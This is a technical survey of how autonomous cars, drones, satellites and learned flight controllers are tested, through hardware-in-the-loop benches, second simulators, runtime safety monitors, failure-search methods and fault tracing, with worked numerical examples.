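The generated tests roughly reproduced the rig's earlier results. The success rate for overtaking with 10% of frames dropped was 62.3%, almost 8 percentage points higher than in the hand-prepared tests. In the other two scenarios, the results with the modular software differed by at most 3.5 points. Overtaking was still the most sensitive scenario, and control was still the most sensitive part of the software. *FaultGene* had learned from tests prepared on the same rig, so this agreement shows that it can recreate known kinds of failure but leaves open whether it can find new ones. It also ignores timing when generating tests, so it cannot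 target scenes in which the computer misses a deadline.

### A whole vehicle on a test bench

A vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) test adds the car's own motors, brakes, steering and wiring. *From Code to Road* describes a test bench for a central car server, one powerful computer that takes over functions now spread across many small control units. Engineers from the Technical University of Munich and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, removed the wheels of an electric Volkswagen ID Buzz and connected its axles to a dynamometer, a machine that resists them as a road would. The bench also applies force to the steering.

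The test runs as follows:

1. A simulation computer shows the central server a virtual street.
2. The server sends steering, throttle and brake commands every 20 ms.
3. Two gateway computers check the commands and pass them to the van's own control units. If the main connection fails, the second gateway offers limited control.
4. The bench measures how the van responds, and the simulator moves a virtual copy of the van in the same way.

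In the emergency braking test, a person stands in front of a real camera on the stationary van. When the software detects them, the simulator places a virtual person on the road, and both the real and the virtual van brake. This tests detection and braking on real hardware without putting anyone at risk.

The timing is less realistic. The simulator waits for the driving software to finish, but the van's motors cannot pause. If the software needs 100 ms for a 50 ms step, a van at 15 m/s covers 1.5 m on the bench while the simulated traffic advances by only 50 ms. The central server is also a workstation with a desktop graphics card, so its speed is a poor guide to that of a production computer. The camera detection runs at only five frames per second. In the pedestrian scene, waiting for two frames could take 400 ms, and with that delay the car would hit the pedestrian at about 6 m/s.

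In a lane-keeping test, the virtual van stayed within an average of 5 cm of the lane's centre. The engineers have not yet compared the bench with drives on a real road.

Kaiser and colleagues did make such a comparison, with an automated shuttle bus that follows a cyclist. On the bench, a real person rides a stationary bicycle, and the bus's camera sees an animated cyclist making the same movements. The team performed each of three manoeuvres twice on the bench and twice on a proving ground, at a target cycling speed of about 4.5 km/h. They judged the bus's paths in the two settings to be similar when the cyclist's speed was similar. This is early evidence that the bench works for slow manoeuvres, because the study had 12 runs and set no numerical limit for "similar".

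They also measured the delay between the cyclist's movements and the images on the screen. It averaged 138 ms for arm movements, 225 ms for steering and about 200 ms for braking. A person walking moves only 28 cm in 225 ms. In the pedestrian scene, however, the car has 33 ms to spare, so the correct build would fail if a person's movements reached the camera 225 ms late.

### The cost of real hardware

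A SIL test can run faster than real time, and a team can start thousands of copies in a data centre. A HIL rig with physical devices runs in real time and usually handles one test at a time. *FaultGene* assumes 10 minutes for each run and 2 minutes to set it up, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. Those runs are enough for 34 scenarios at 29 runs each, the number calculated earlier for a fault that occurs in 10% of runs. Automatic test writing reduces the preparation for 20 types of fault from an estimated 240 hours to just over three, but it doesn't shorten the 200 hours of testing.

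At 12 minutes each, the 120 million tests mentioned in the introduction would take one rig about 2,700 years, so teams have to choose which tests to run on the real computer.

Yu and colleagues say their rig's hardware costs less than $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. The $5,000 figure covers a workstation, a Jetson and the network connections, but not camera signal cards, real steering parts or staff. They also claim that the rig is 90 times as time-efficient as road testing, but they base this on assumptions about budgets, working hours and set-up times rather than a measured comparison.

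Rigs also need maintenance. Connectors wear out, and someone has to install the right firmware and keep each rig matched to the current vehicle. A loose cable can look like a software fault, which is the problem Blackburn described in the shuttle laboratory.

### What remains simulated

Most HIL rigs bypass the camera lens, so a smeared windscreen, headlight glare or a drop of water on the camera appears only if someone has modelled it. Placing a screen in front of the camera includes the lens in the test, but raindrops shown on the screen are still only part of the image.

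The road surface is also simulated. The van on the ID Buzz bench has no wheels, so the bench has to calculate how much grip its tyres would have. If the model assumes dry asphalt but the real street is covered in wet leaves, the van can still slide into a pedestrian even though its brakes worked perfectly on the bench.

A program usually controls the other people in the simulation. The cyclist in Berlin is a real person, but knows that the bus on the screen cannot hit them, and might brake, swerve or look over their shoulder much sooner on a real street.

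## Testing learned controllers for robots, aircraft and spacecraft

Many control policies for drones, robots and spacecraft are trained in simulators. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program lets a neural network control a simulated machine, scores the result and adjusts the network's weights to raise the score, often over millions of attempts. If the team tests the finished policy in the same simulator, the score will usually be higher than the policy would earn on the real machine.

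### Why the training simulator overrates the policy

Every simulator is slightly wrong, and the size of the error depends on the policy. If a drone simulator lets the motors change thrust instantly, which real motors cannot do, it will overrate a policy that switches rapidly between full and zero thrust but score a smooth policy about right. Training in that simulator tends to produce rapidly switching policies, because it reinforces whatever raises the score.

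The bias appears even when the simulator's errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Suppose twenty policies each succeed in 80% of real attempts, giving each a true score of 0.80. Each simulated score includes an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The team picks the policy with the highest simulated score. The highest of twenty such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen policy's expected simulated score is 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.05, or about 0.89, although it still succeeds in only 80% of real attempts.

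| Policies compared | Expected score of the best-looking one | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Running more simulated attempts doesn't help, because the simulator makes the same error each time. If the policies' true scores differ, choosing the one with the highest simulated score still helps, but the gain is smaller than it seems. If the true scores also had a standard deviation of 0.05, the policy that scored highest of twenty in the simulator would score about 0.93 there and 0.87 in reality.

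Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the *simulation optimization bias*. They write J(θ) for the average score of a policy with weights θ over all plausible versions of the physical system, and Ĵₙ(θ) for its average over the n versions used in training. The bias is

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

The first term is the expected simulated score of the policy that looks best, and the second is the highest score any policy could truly achieve. The truly best policy is among the candidates and its simulated score is right on average, so the first term cannot be lower than the second. Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected simulated maximum never rises as n grows, which supports training on many versions of the simulator. This argument assumes that the real system resembles one of those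 versions. If every version leaves out the motor delay, adding more of them doesn't correct the error.

### Testing in a second simulator

One remedy is to run the finished policy in a simulator that other people built with different equations. If its errors are unrelated to those of the training simulator, the expected score in the example falls back to 0.80. If the two simulators share a motor model, some of the bias remains. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the expected score is 0.85. The team also can't keep using the second simulator to choose between policies, because retraining until a policy passes there makes that simulator part of the training.

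In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a second simulator, but did not use its results to choose which version of their policy network to keep. Their drone, 38 cm wide and 10 cm high, flies through an 80 by 25 cm gap that swings like a pendulum. The policy receives the positions of the gap's corners in the camera image and the drone's attitude and rotation rate, and sends thrust and rotation commands 60 times per second. They kept the version of the network that did best in validation, and this kind of selection raises a simulated score.

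| Setting | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 99.3% | 1,000 |
| More detailed simulator | 81% | 100 |
| Real drone | 80% | 10 |

The second simulator came much closer to the real result, though ten flights give only a rough figure. Bianco and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%, which is compatible with a true rate of 81% but also with 60%. The flights are inconsistent with the training score of 99.3%, because at that rate the chance of two or more failures in ten flights would be only about 0.2%.

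In both failures, the drone flew too low and hit the bottom edge of the gap. Bianco and colleagues suspect an error in the simulated flight dynamics, but cannot rule out the perception software or the starting position.

A team can separate control faults from perception faults by flying the real aircraft towards a virtual target. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) did this after its first test flights went badly, making six attempts at a stationary virtual target and eight at a moving one. The policy could intercept a virtual target and flew much as it had in simulation, so control had transferred to the real aircraft and perception became the most likely cause of the earlier failures.

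*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to replace the conventional controller on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that uses fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. In the training simulator, the policy brought the robot within 10 cm and 20° of a random goal in 92% of attempts. The team then tested the policy in a NASA simulator that uses the same control code as the real robot, where it completed a half-metre undocking manoeuvre. They went on to test it on a granite table, on which the robot floats on a cushion of air, and finally on the space station, where the team reports success.

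The test in the NASA simulator showed that the policy could work inside the robot's software. It could not confirm the 92% figure, because it used a single straight manoeuvre, which is much easier than a range of random goals.

### Varying the physical parameters

In *domain randomization*, the training program changes the simulated machine's physical properties between attempts, so the policy cannot rely on one exact value. Stewart and colleagues varied Astrobee's mass because they did not know whether it would carry equipment during the test. They trained one policy with masses from almost zero to about 18 kg, twice the robot's normal mass. At the normal mass, it succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 92% for the policy they later flew, which had trained on a narrower range. The wider range did not lower the success rate here, but with only one trained policy of each kind, the difference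 could be due to luck in training.

Testers can use the same method to find out where a policy stops working. For a drone, they might reduce the thrust by 5%, 10% and 15%, then delay the commands, then do both, since a policy may tolerate weak thrust or late commands but not the combination. The ranges should extend beyond those used in training, or the test will only cover conditions the policy was trained on. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automatic domain randomization as a test-planning method, along with automated searches for outliers and boundaries.

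Performance can fall sharply outside the training range. Bianco and colleagues also trained a policy only on stationary gaps. It passed through 98.9% of those, but only 6.6% of the swinging ones.

### Correcting the plant model with flight data

Randomization works best if the ranges are centred on the right values, and engineers can often estimate these from recorded motion. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, did this for InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that the universities of Würzburg and TU Berlin developed. After its launch in January 2025, the satellite turned out to be more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's magnetic field kept twisting it. They estimated the satellite's magnetism as follows:

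1. They calculated the torque that must have acted on the satellite from its measured rotation and its moments of inertia, which describe how hard it is to turn.
2. They calculated the torque that the measured magnetic field would exert on a satellite with a given magnetic strength.
3. An optimization program adjusted the magnetic strength, and an assumed constant error in the gyroscope, until the two torques agreed as closely as possible.

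The satellite's estimated magnetic moment along one axis was 0.459 A·m². Its magnetic coils can cancel this, but the set in use reaches only about 0.35 A·m². Roughly 24% remains, which is just inside the ±25% range that Djebko and colleagues used in the final training. The gyroscope error about one axis was 0.76° per second. A satellite that tracks its attitude by adding up uncorrected gyroscope readings would be wrong by 46° after a minute.

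The method treats all external torque as magnetic, so any other torque distorts the estimate. As a check, repeating the calculation with the coils switched on one at a time gave 0.31 to 0.39 A·m², which matches the coils' expected strength.

A corrected model still needs testing on flights that were not used to correct it. *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a new drone simulator, compares several simulators by measuring how far the simulated positions are from the real ones when the same trajectories are flown. For one small drone, the new simulator's error was at least 46% smaller than those of widely used alternatives. These figures come from its developers and cover a chosen set of trajectories. The new simulator was also more accurate than CrazySim, which runs the drone's latest firmware, so running the shipped code does not make up for a less accurate plant model.

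These comparisons require an independent measurement of the drone's true position. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* describes an indoor arena, 7 m by 7 m and 4 m high, where 16 cameras track the drone.

### Running the exported network through the deployment code

During training, a policy usually runs in a general machine-learning library. On the vehicle, a different program reads the weights from a file, converts the sensor readings into the network's inputs, runs the network and converts its outputs into motor commands. Djebko and colleagues wrote a small program for InnoCube's processor that runs the network once per second, taking 38 ms each time. The training simulator never runs the vehicle's program, so a policy can score well in training even if that program has faults.

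The table gives typical faults, with illustrative values based on the satellite and the drone.

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | The network expects degrees per second but receives radians per second. | A rotation of 5° per second arrives as 0.087, and the policy barely slows it. |
| Wrong joint order | The simulator lists a four-legged robot's joints leg by leg, but the motor controller lists all the hips first. | A command for a knee moves a hip. |
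| Missing scaling | The program forgets to divide the satellite's wheel speeds by 16,384. | A speed of 500 rpm arrives as 500 instead of 0.03. |
| Wrong control rate | A drone policy trained at 60 decisions per second runs at 30. | The drone travels twice as far between corrections. |
| Missing sign change | The program leaves out a step that the training code performs. | The network receives inputs that it never saw in training. |

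The last fault could easily occur on a satellite. Its software stores the attitude as a *quaternion*, a set of four numbers, and reversing all four signs leaves the attitude unchanged. Djebko and colleagues always convert the attitude error to the version whose first number is positive. Without this step, the satellite might turn the long way round.

To find such faults, engineers can run a back-to-back test, in which they feed the same raw sensor values, recorded in the training simulator, to the training code and the deployment program and compare the outputs. This can reveal a 5% scaling error that would look like slightly clumsy flying in closed loop. They then connect the deployment program to the second simulator, where a simulated robot would probably fall at its first step if the program had the joints in the wrong order.

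Neither test catches a mistake that the simulator and the deployment program share. If a positive command means clockwise rotation in both, but the real wheel is mounted the other way round, every simulated run passes. To find the mistake, the engineers have to send a small command to the real wheel and watch which way it turns.

The vehicle may also impose limits that were absent from training. Djebko and colleagues trained their original policy on wheels that could change speed by 336 rpm per second. Shortly before the policy's first use in orbit, on 30 October 2025, the project tightened its safety limits, which capped this rate, and so the wheels' torque, at 50 rpm per second. The policy still turned the satellite to its target, in 114 seconds. The team then trained it further in a simulation with the new limits on wheel speed, torque and rotation, by which time the torque cap had been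 raised to 100 rpm per second.

### The same turn in simulation and in orbit

On 17 December 2025, the retrained policy carried out seven manoeuvres in orbit. The last six were the same 120° turn, and Djebko and colleagues also simulated each one. They counted the satellite as settled once it had stayed within 1° of its target on every axis for 15 seconds.

| | Simulation | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to settle | 36–38 s | 44–96 s |
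| Largest average error on any axis after settling | 0.17° | 0.13° |

The simulation predicted the final accuracy well but the settling time badly. If the only requirement were to settle within 1°, all six turns would pass in both simulation and orbit. If the satellite also had to settle within 60 seconds, all six would pass in simulation, but four would fail in orbit.

The simulator did not model several faults in the satellite's reaction wheels. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up, and sometimes also near zero speed. Djebko and colleagues chose not to add these faults to the simulator and retrain the policy, because they wanted to see how it handled faults that were not in its training.

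The accuracy figures have a weakness because the same gyroscope supplied the policy's input and measured its error. If the gyroscope drifts, the policy follows the drift and the recorded error stays small. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine this uncertainty precisely without an outside reference. InnoCube's conventional controller settled within 1° in only three of its seven manoeuvres, but the satellite's original mission required an accuracy of just 17°, and nobody had tuned the controller for greater accuracy.

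*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a comparison of learned drone controllers, found a similar pattern. The controllers eventually reached their target exactly in both simulation and experiment, but a measure that gives more weight to errors the longer they last was 35% to 60% higher in the experiments.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test flight-control software. In December 2022, four teams flew learned policies on it in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The policies flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reports no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, without saying how large they were.

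In later flights, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, coming within about 600 m of it. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. Rapid changes help engineers correct faults, but each one creates a new build, so a success on an early flight is only indirect evidence about the final version.

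Lockheed Martin has since flown a learned policy for evading missiles on the same aircraft. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), the company trained it on billions of simulated missions and tested it in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator before the flights. The company says over 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", but gives no success rate, so outsiders cannot compare the flights with the simulation.

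These flights test control much more thoroughly than perception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A flights did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. A policy that receives an opponent's exact position may do much worse with a radar that loses track of the opponent. The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A.

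Safeguards also limited what the policies could do. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes the X-62A's *safety trips* as monitoring more than 200 limits. A safety pilot was on board, and the test rules set further limits, such as the 10,000-foot minimum altitude reported in Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credits the safety trips with letting engineers update a policy from flight data and fly the new version within hours.

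### A safety monitor around the policy

A *runtime assurance* system is a conventional program that checks a policy's commands and can overrule them. Once it is added, the system under test is no longer the policy alone but the two together.

InnoCube has a simple monitor that limits the speed and torque of the reaction wheels. If the satellite exceeds a limit, for example by rotating faster than 20° per second, the monitor switches the policy off and sends no further commands. This is safe because the solar panels produce enough power even while the satellite tumbles. The monitor never had to switch off the policy during the experiments.

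An aircraft cannot simply stop sending commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for the X-62A called Guardrails, which gradually takes over as the aircraft approaches a limit. It repeats three steps:

1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as pulling up into level flight.
2. It finds the point in that manoeuvre where the aircraft would come closest to breaking a limit.
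3. The smaller that margin is, the more weight it gives to the backup manoeuvre over the original command.

Suppose the minimum altitude is 3,000 m and the aircraft is diving through 3,600 m. If it would lose another 400 m while pulling up, the margin is 200 m and the policy can keep most of its control. At 3,450 m, the margin is only 50 m, so Guardrails pulls up much more firmly. But the predicted loss depends on a model of the aircraft. If the aircraft actually loses 500 m, it drops to 2,950 m, below the minimum. A test whose simulator uses the same aircraft model as the monitor can't detect this error, because every simulated pull-up goes exactly as predicted.

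A monitor can also hide a worsening policy. Suppose a policy would fly below the minimum altitude in 100 of 1,000 simulated flights, and the monitor prevents 98% of these violations. Only two flights fail, so the pass rate is 99.8%. If an update triples the violations the policy would commit to 300, the same monitor lets six through, and the pass rate falls only to 99.4%. Testers should therefore record how often the monitor intervenes and what the policy commanded each time, and also run the policy without the monitor in simulation. If the monitor was active during training, the policy may have come to depend on it, because diving towards the limit never led to a crash.

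The monitor needs its own tests, with worse commands than a good policy would give. Singletary and colleagues asked a human pilot to try to break the limits on acceleration, altitude and position. Guardrails kept the aircraft within those limits in all 14 test scenarios, over five flights. A team can run a similar test in simulation by replacing the policy with a program that always commands a dive.

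## Searching for failures and working out their cause

Developers can describe a scenario as a list of numbers, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking pace and the brightness of the street. There are far too many combinations to run them all, so developers need a method for choosing which to run. They also need an oracle that correctly judges whether each run passed, and a way to find the cause when one fails.

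To compare the methods, suppose the pedestrian scene varies only in the distance at which the pedestrian appears. The car drives at 15 m/s, starts to slow after 0.3 seconds and needs 19.5 m to stop, so it hits anyone who appears closer than that. The team doesn't know this limit, but it knows from recorded drives that the distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 35 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. The limit is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, so the true failure rate is 0.097%, or about one scene in 1,000.

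### Estimating how often the car fails

*Random sampling* is the simplest method:

1. Draw a scenario at random from the distribution that describes real traffic.
2. Run it and note whether the car fails.
3. After n runs, divide the number of failures, k, by n.

If k of n runs fail, the estimated failure rate is k/n, and its standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the true rate. Rare failures therefore take many runs to measure precisely. For a true rate of about 1 in 1,030, bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the rate would take about 103,000 runs, or more than two years on a HIL rig at 12 minutes per run.

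*Importance sampling* draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards:

1. Choose a distribution q that produces more failures than the real distribution p.
2. Draw n scenarios from q and run them.
3. Count a failure in scenario x as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, add these weights up and divide by n.

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failed runs

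For the pedestrian scene, a few trial runs might show roughly where failures begin. The team could then centre q on 19.5 m and keep the standard deviation at 5 m, so that about half the runs fail. A failure at 18 m counts as 0.0032 of a failure, because q produces that distance about 310 times as often as real traffic does. With these weights, about 350 runs give the same precision as 103,000 random ones.

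The method works only if q covers every way the car can fail. Suppose that when the pedestrian appears more than 45 m ahead, the planner tries to steer around them instead of stopping, and clips them. This happens in 2.3% of real scenes, so the true failure rate is 2.4%. But q almost never produces distances that long, so the team would almost certainly miss this fault and still report a rate of about 0.1%.

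### What 3,000 passes establish

Often a team runs many random scenarios and sees no failure at all. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 3,000 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If one fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. The build in the example, whose failure rate is 0.097%, would pass all 3,000 runs about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 runs without a failure.

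The bound applies only to the distribution the team sampled. If pedestrians on the streets where the car will operate appear at an average of 30 m instead of 35 m, the same build fails in 1.8% of scenes, 18 times the bound.

The runs must also be independent. If all 3,000 scenes come from 30 streets, a fault that depends on street layout has only 30 chances to appear, and the bound for such faults is almost 10%. An oracle that misses half of all failures doubles the bound for independent runs from 0.1% to 0.2%.

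### Looking for failures directly

A team that wants to repair faults cares less about how often they occur, so it can steer the search towards them. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that groups these search methods into optimisation, path planning, reinforcement learning and sampling.

*Optimisation* looks for scenarios with a low safety margin:

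1. Run a few starting scenarios.
2. Score each one by how close the car came to failing, for example by the gap it left to the pedestrian.
3. Keep the scenarios with the smallest gaps, change them slightly and run them again.
4. Repeat until the car fails or time runs out.

In the example, the car stops 15.5 m short of the pedestrian when the pedestrian appears at 35 m and 5.5 m short at 25 m, so the search soon moves to distances below 20 m. The team can then locate the limit by repeatedly halving the interval between a pass and a failure. Starting from 15 m and 35 m, eight more runs narrow the interval to 8 cm. According to the Department of Defense, such boundary searches also help testers decide where to concentrate real-world tests.

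*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used optimisation to search for faults in the planner of Baidu's Apollo 7.0. The search started from 712 scenarios, each combining a task for the car, such as turning right at a traffic light, with the behaviour of one other vehicle. A genetic algorithm repeatedly changed the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed and kept the scenarios with the best scores. In nine-hour comparisons, the full method found ten distinct faults, compared with four for random testing.

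*SafePlanner* scores each run partly by the average distance to the other vehicle. An average can hide a brief near miss, so the search might find collisions sooner if the score used the smallest distance instead. The search also covers only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, so it could not produce the pedestrian scene.

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, search for failures around near misses. Their tool, Foresee, predicts where the car could be in the next moments, finds the points where the car almost failed, and tries small changes around each one. In CARLA, it found 129% more failures than a random approach and was about 2.5 times as fast.

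The share of failed runs in such a search does not measure how often the car would fail on the road. Kim and colleagues' 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, or 2.5%, but the algorithm had chosen those tests because earlier ones came close to failing. In the pedestrian example, a search that reaches 19.5 m on its 20th run and tries nearby distances for the next 80 might record 40 failures in 100 runs, even though the true failure rate is 0.097%.

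*Adaptive stress testing* looks for a likely sequence of events that leads to a failure:

1. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a lost camera image or a change in how the pedestrian walks.
2. The simulator advances by one step.
3. The program adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the run's score. If the run ends without a failure, it subtracts a penalty that grows with the remaining gap.
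4. After each run, a reinforcement-learning or tree-search algorithm adjusts the choices to raise the score.

Suppose the pedestrian appears at 20 m, so the car normally stops half a metre short. A lost image has a probability of 1% and causes a collision, so it scores ln 0.01 = −4.6. A pedestrian stumbling a metre towards the car also causes a collision, but this has a probability of 0.01% and scores −9.2. The search therefore favours the lost image, which is probably the more useful fault to repair first. However, the score describes only one sequence of events, while the total failure rate includes every sequence that ends in a collision. Errors in the probabilities that the team supplied also carry over into the score.

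### Oracles and their mistakes

An oracle can pass a run in which the car drove badly or fail one in which it drove well.

| Oracle | Bad run that it passes | Good run that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car passes 10 cm from the pedestrian at full speed. | The pedestrian walks into the side of the stationary car. |
| Time to collision below 1 second | The car passes 10 cm from the pedestrian, but their predicted paths never meet. | The car brakes hard and stops 3.5 m short. |
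| Violation of a written rule | The car breaks no rule but never sets off again. | The car crosses a solid line to avoid the pedestrian. |
| Difference from the previous build | Both builds wait for five frames instead of two. | The new build detects the pedestrian sooner and brakes earlier. |

A collision oracle is easy to write but can miss most of the faults in a planner. At least 407 of the 520 hazardous behaviours in *SafePlanner* involved a car that got stuck or did not complete its task, so a collision oracle alone would have caught at most 113. The collision oracle did better in *DriveFuzz* (2022), an earlier study of whole driving systems, where it helped find 76% of the bugs, many of which made the car lose control.

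*Time to collision* is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. When the pedestrian appears, the time to collision is 20 m divided by 15 m/s, or 1.33 seconds. If the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and stops 3.5 m short, the gap at speed v is 3.5 + v²/15, so the time to collision is 3.5/v + v/15. This falls to 0.97 seconds when the car is travelling at about 7 m/s, so the run fails a one-second threshold. Time to collision is calculated as if the car will keep its current speed, although it is already braking.

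Rule-based oracles can catch faults that don't cause a crash. *SAFLITE* (2024) includes a policy for when a drone may switch to a mode that makes it flip over. The drone must be more than 10 m above the ground, tilt less than 45 degrees, have enough throttle and already be in one of two permitted modes. A switch during an automatic mission breaks the policy even if the drone lands safely. Somebody has to write each rule correctly, because a rule that checks the wrong signal can pass a dangerous run. An oracle that checks only the reported mode, for example, would miss a PX4 fault in which the drone reports that it has paused but keeps flying to its next waypoint.

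That fault comes from *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model as the oracle. The model receives a suspected fault and the flight log, and decides whether the fault occurred. On 50 logs, half of them with a real fault, it found 19 of the 25 faults and raised three false alarms. Without a description of the suspected fault, it found 18 and raised 11 false alarms. The sample is small and balanced, whereas in a system that rarely fails, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real faults.

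### Defects found in real software

Studies count defects in different ways. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) counts failures across repeated searches, so it can count the same defect many times. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) counts types of failure in a drone system built on PX4.

| Study | Software | Found | Confirmation |
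|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | PX4 and ArduPilot | 105 logic flaws | two experts checked each one |
| Kim and colleagues | Apollo 7.0 | 15 causes of 520 hazardous behaviours | patches removed four causes |
| *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* | drone system with PX4 | 7 types of failure | four of the six tested in flight occurred there too |
| *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* | Apollo, Autoware and four other systems | 391 to 552 failures per system | the study attributes at least 80.1% to the driving systems |
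| *DriveFuzz* | Autoware, CARLA and a driving program for CARLA | 34 bugs | developers confirmed 8 in Autoware and acknowledged 2 in CARLA |

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report that the software's developers confirmed their findings. Their checks are still useful, particularly the patches, because a repair that makes a failure disappear is good evidence of its cause. But a developer might consider some of the reported behaviour intended, or impossible in normal use.

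Even so, the searches can find faults that ordinary testing misses. The developers of the drone system had run thousands of hours of simulation and flown hundreds of real flights in 18 months but had found only one of the seven types of failure.

Liang and colleagues' method starts with the source code. One language model reads the code that handles a particular command and suggests possible faults, and another writes a SIL test for each. The first model suggested 428 faults, but 235 of them depended on hardware such as a camera mount or a gripper, so the researchers could not test them in SIL. The oracle rejected 46 of the remaining 193, and the two experts rejected another 40. Removing two duplicates left 105.

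More than half of these, 57, concern invalid or mishandled commands. For example, ArduPilot accepts a negative number of repetitions for a servo movement and may treat it as a huge positive one. In another 29, parts of the software have conflicting information about the state of the flight. For instance, a PX4 mission may have a waypoint 50 m above the home position. If the operator raises the home position by 20 m during the flight, the drone still flies to the old height, but the arrival check uses a height 20 m higher, so the drone may stay near the waypoint and never continue its mission. The others include 11 departures from the standard for drone commands and 8 safeguards that did not work properly, such as a no-fly zone that the drone could enter.

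One fault in Apollo arose because its planner allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are at most 3.8 m apart. On one road they were 3.88 m apart, so the car never reached its destination lane and gave no explanation to the driver. In another case, the car detected a stopped vehicle about 20 m ahead and needed only about 6.5 m to brake, but hit it because the planner, which favours a comfortable ride, did not brake as hard as it could.

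Developers also make many of their fixes in planning code. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) counts 548 instances of fixes to program logic in the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware.

### Tracing a failure to one part of the software

After a failure, engineers have to locate the fault, explain how it caused the failure and repair it. Shaw and colleagues searched ten years of research on driving systems and found only 15 studies of these tasks. They point out that a single run can call each module hundreds or thousands of times, and that every output influences later inputs. A collision may therefore result from a small error several seconds earlier. Comparing the lines of code that run in passed and failed tests helps less than it does in ordinary software, because both kinds of test run much of the same code.

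Engineers usually begin by replaying the failure, as *DriveFuzz* did to find the causes of the failures it reports. Cheng and colleagues warn that when several teams investigate the same test drive, a team that looks only at its own records may blame one module for a fault that involves both software and hardware.

The next step is to replace one module's output with the true value from the simulator and run the scene again. Suppose the team doesn't yet know that the build waits for five frames instead of two:

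| Output replaced with the true value | Result |
|---|---|
| None | hits the pedestrian at almost 8 m/s |
| Detections in each frame | hits the pedestrian at almost 8 m/s |
| List of confirmed objects | stops 3.5 m short |

Supplying correct detections doesn't prevent the collision, but supplying a correct list of confirmed objects does, so the fault seems to lie in the rule that confirms detections. However, the correct list arrives without the normal 0.2-second wait for two frames. That head start could prevent the collision even if the real fault were elsewhere, such as in brakes that respond 50 ms late, and the engineer would blame the wrong module. To avoid this, she can release the correct list only after two frames. The build with the five-frame fault then still stops in time, but the car with slow brakes still hits the pedestrian.

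*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) uses a related method on openpilot, which combines camera and radar data. The researchers rerun scenes under changed conditions to check whether the way openpilot combines the data caused the failure. To make the runs comparable, they modified openpilot so that its internal messages always arrive on time and in the same order. They argue that this should only improve its driving, so the errors they found should be real. But tests of the modified software cannot reveal errors that late messages cause.

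Engineers can also record what happens inside the software, which the Department of Defense's guidebook calls *cognitive instrumentation*. The recordings cover sensor readings, the software's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that lead to each decision. In the pedestrian scene, a recording might show that the detector recognised the pedestrian in the first frame, the confirmation rule accepted them in the fifth and the planner braked at once. According to the guidebook, such recordings can help testers distinguish coding errors from unsuitable algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors.

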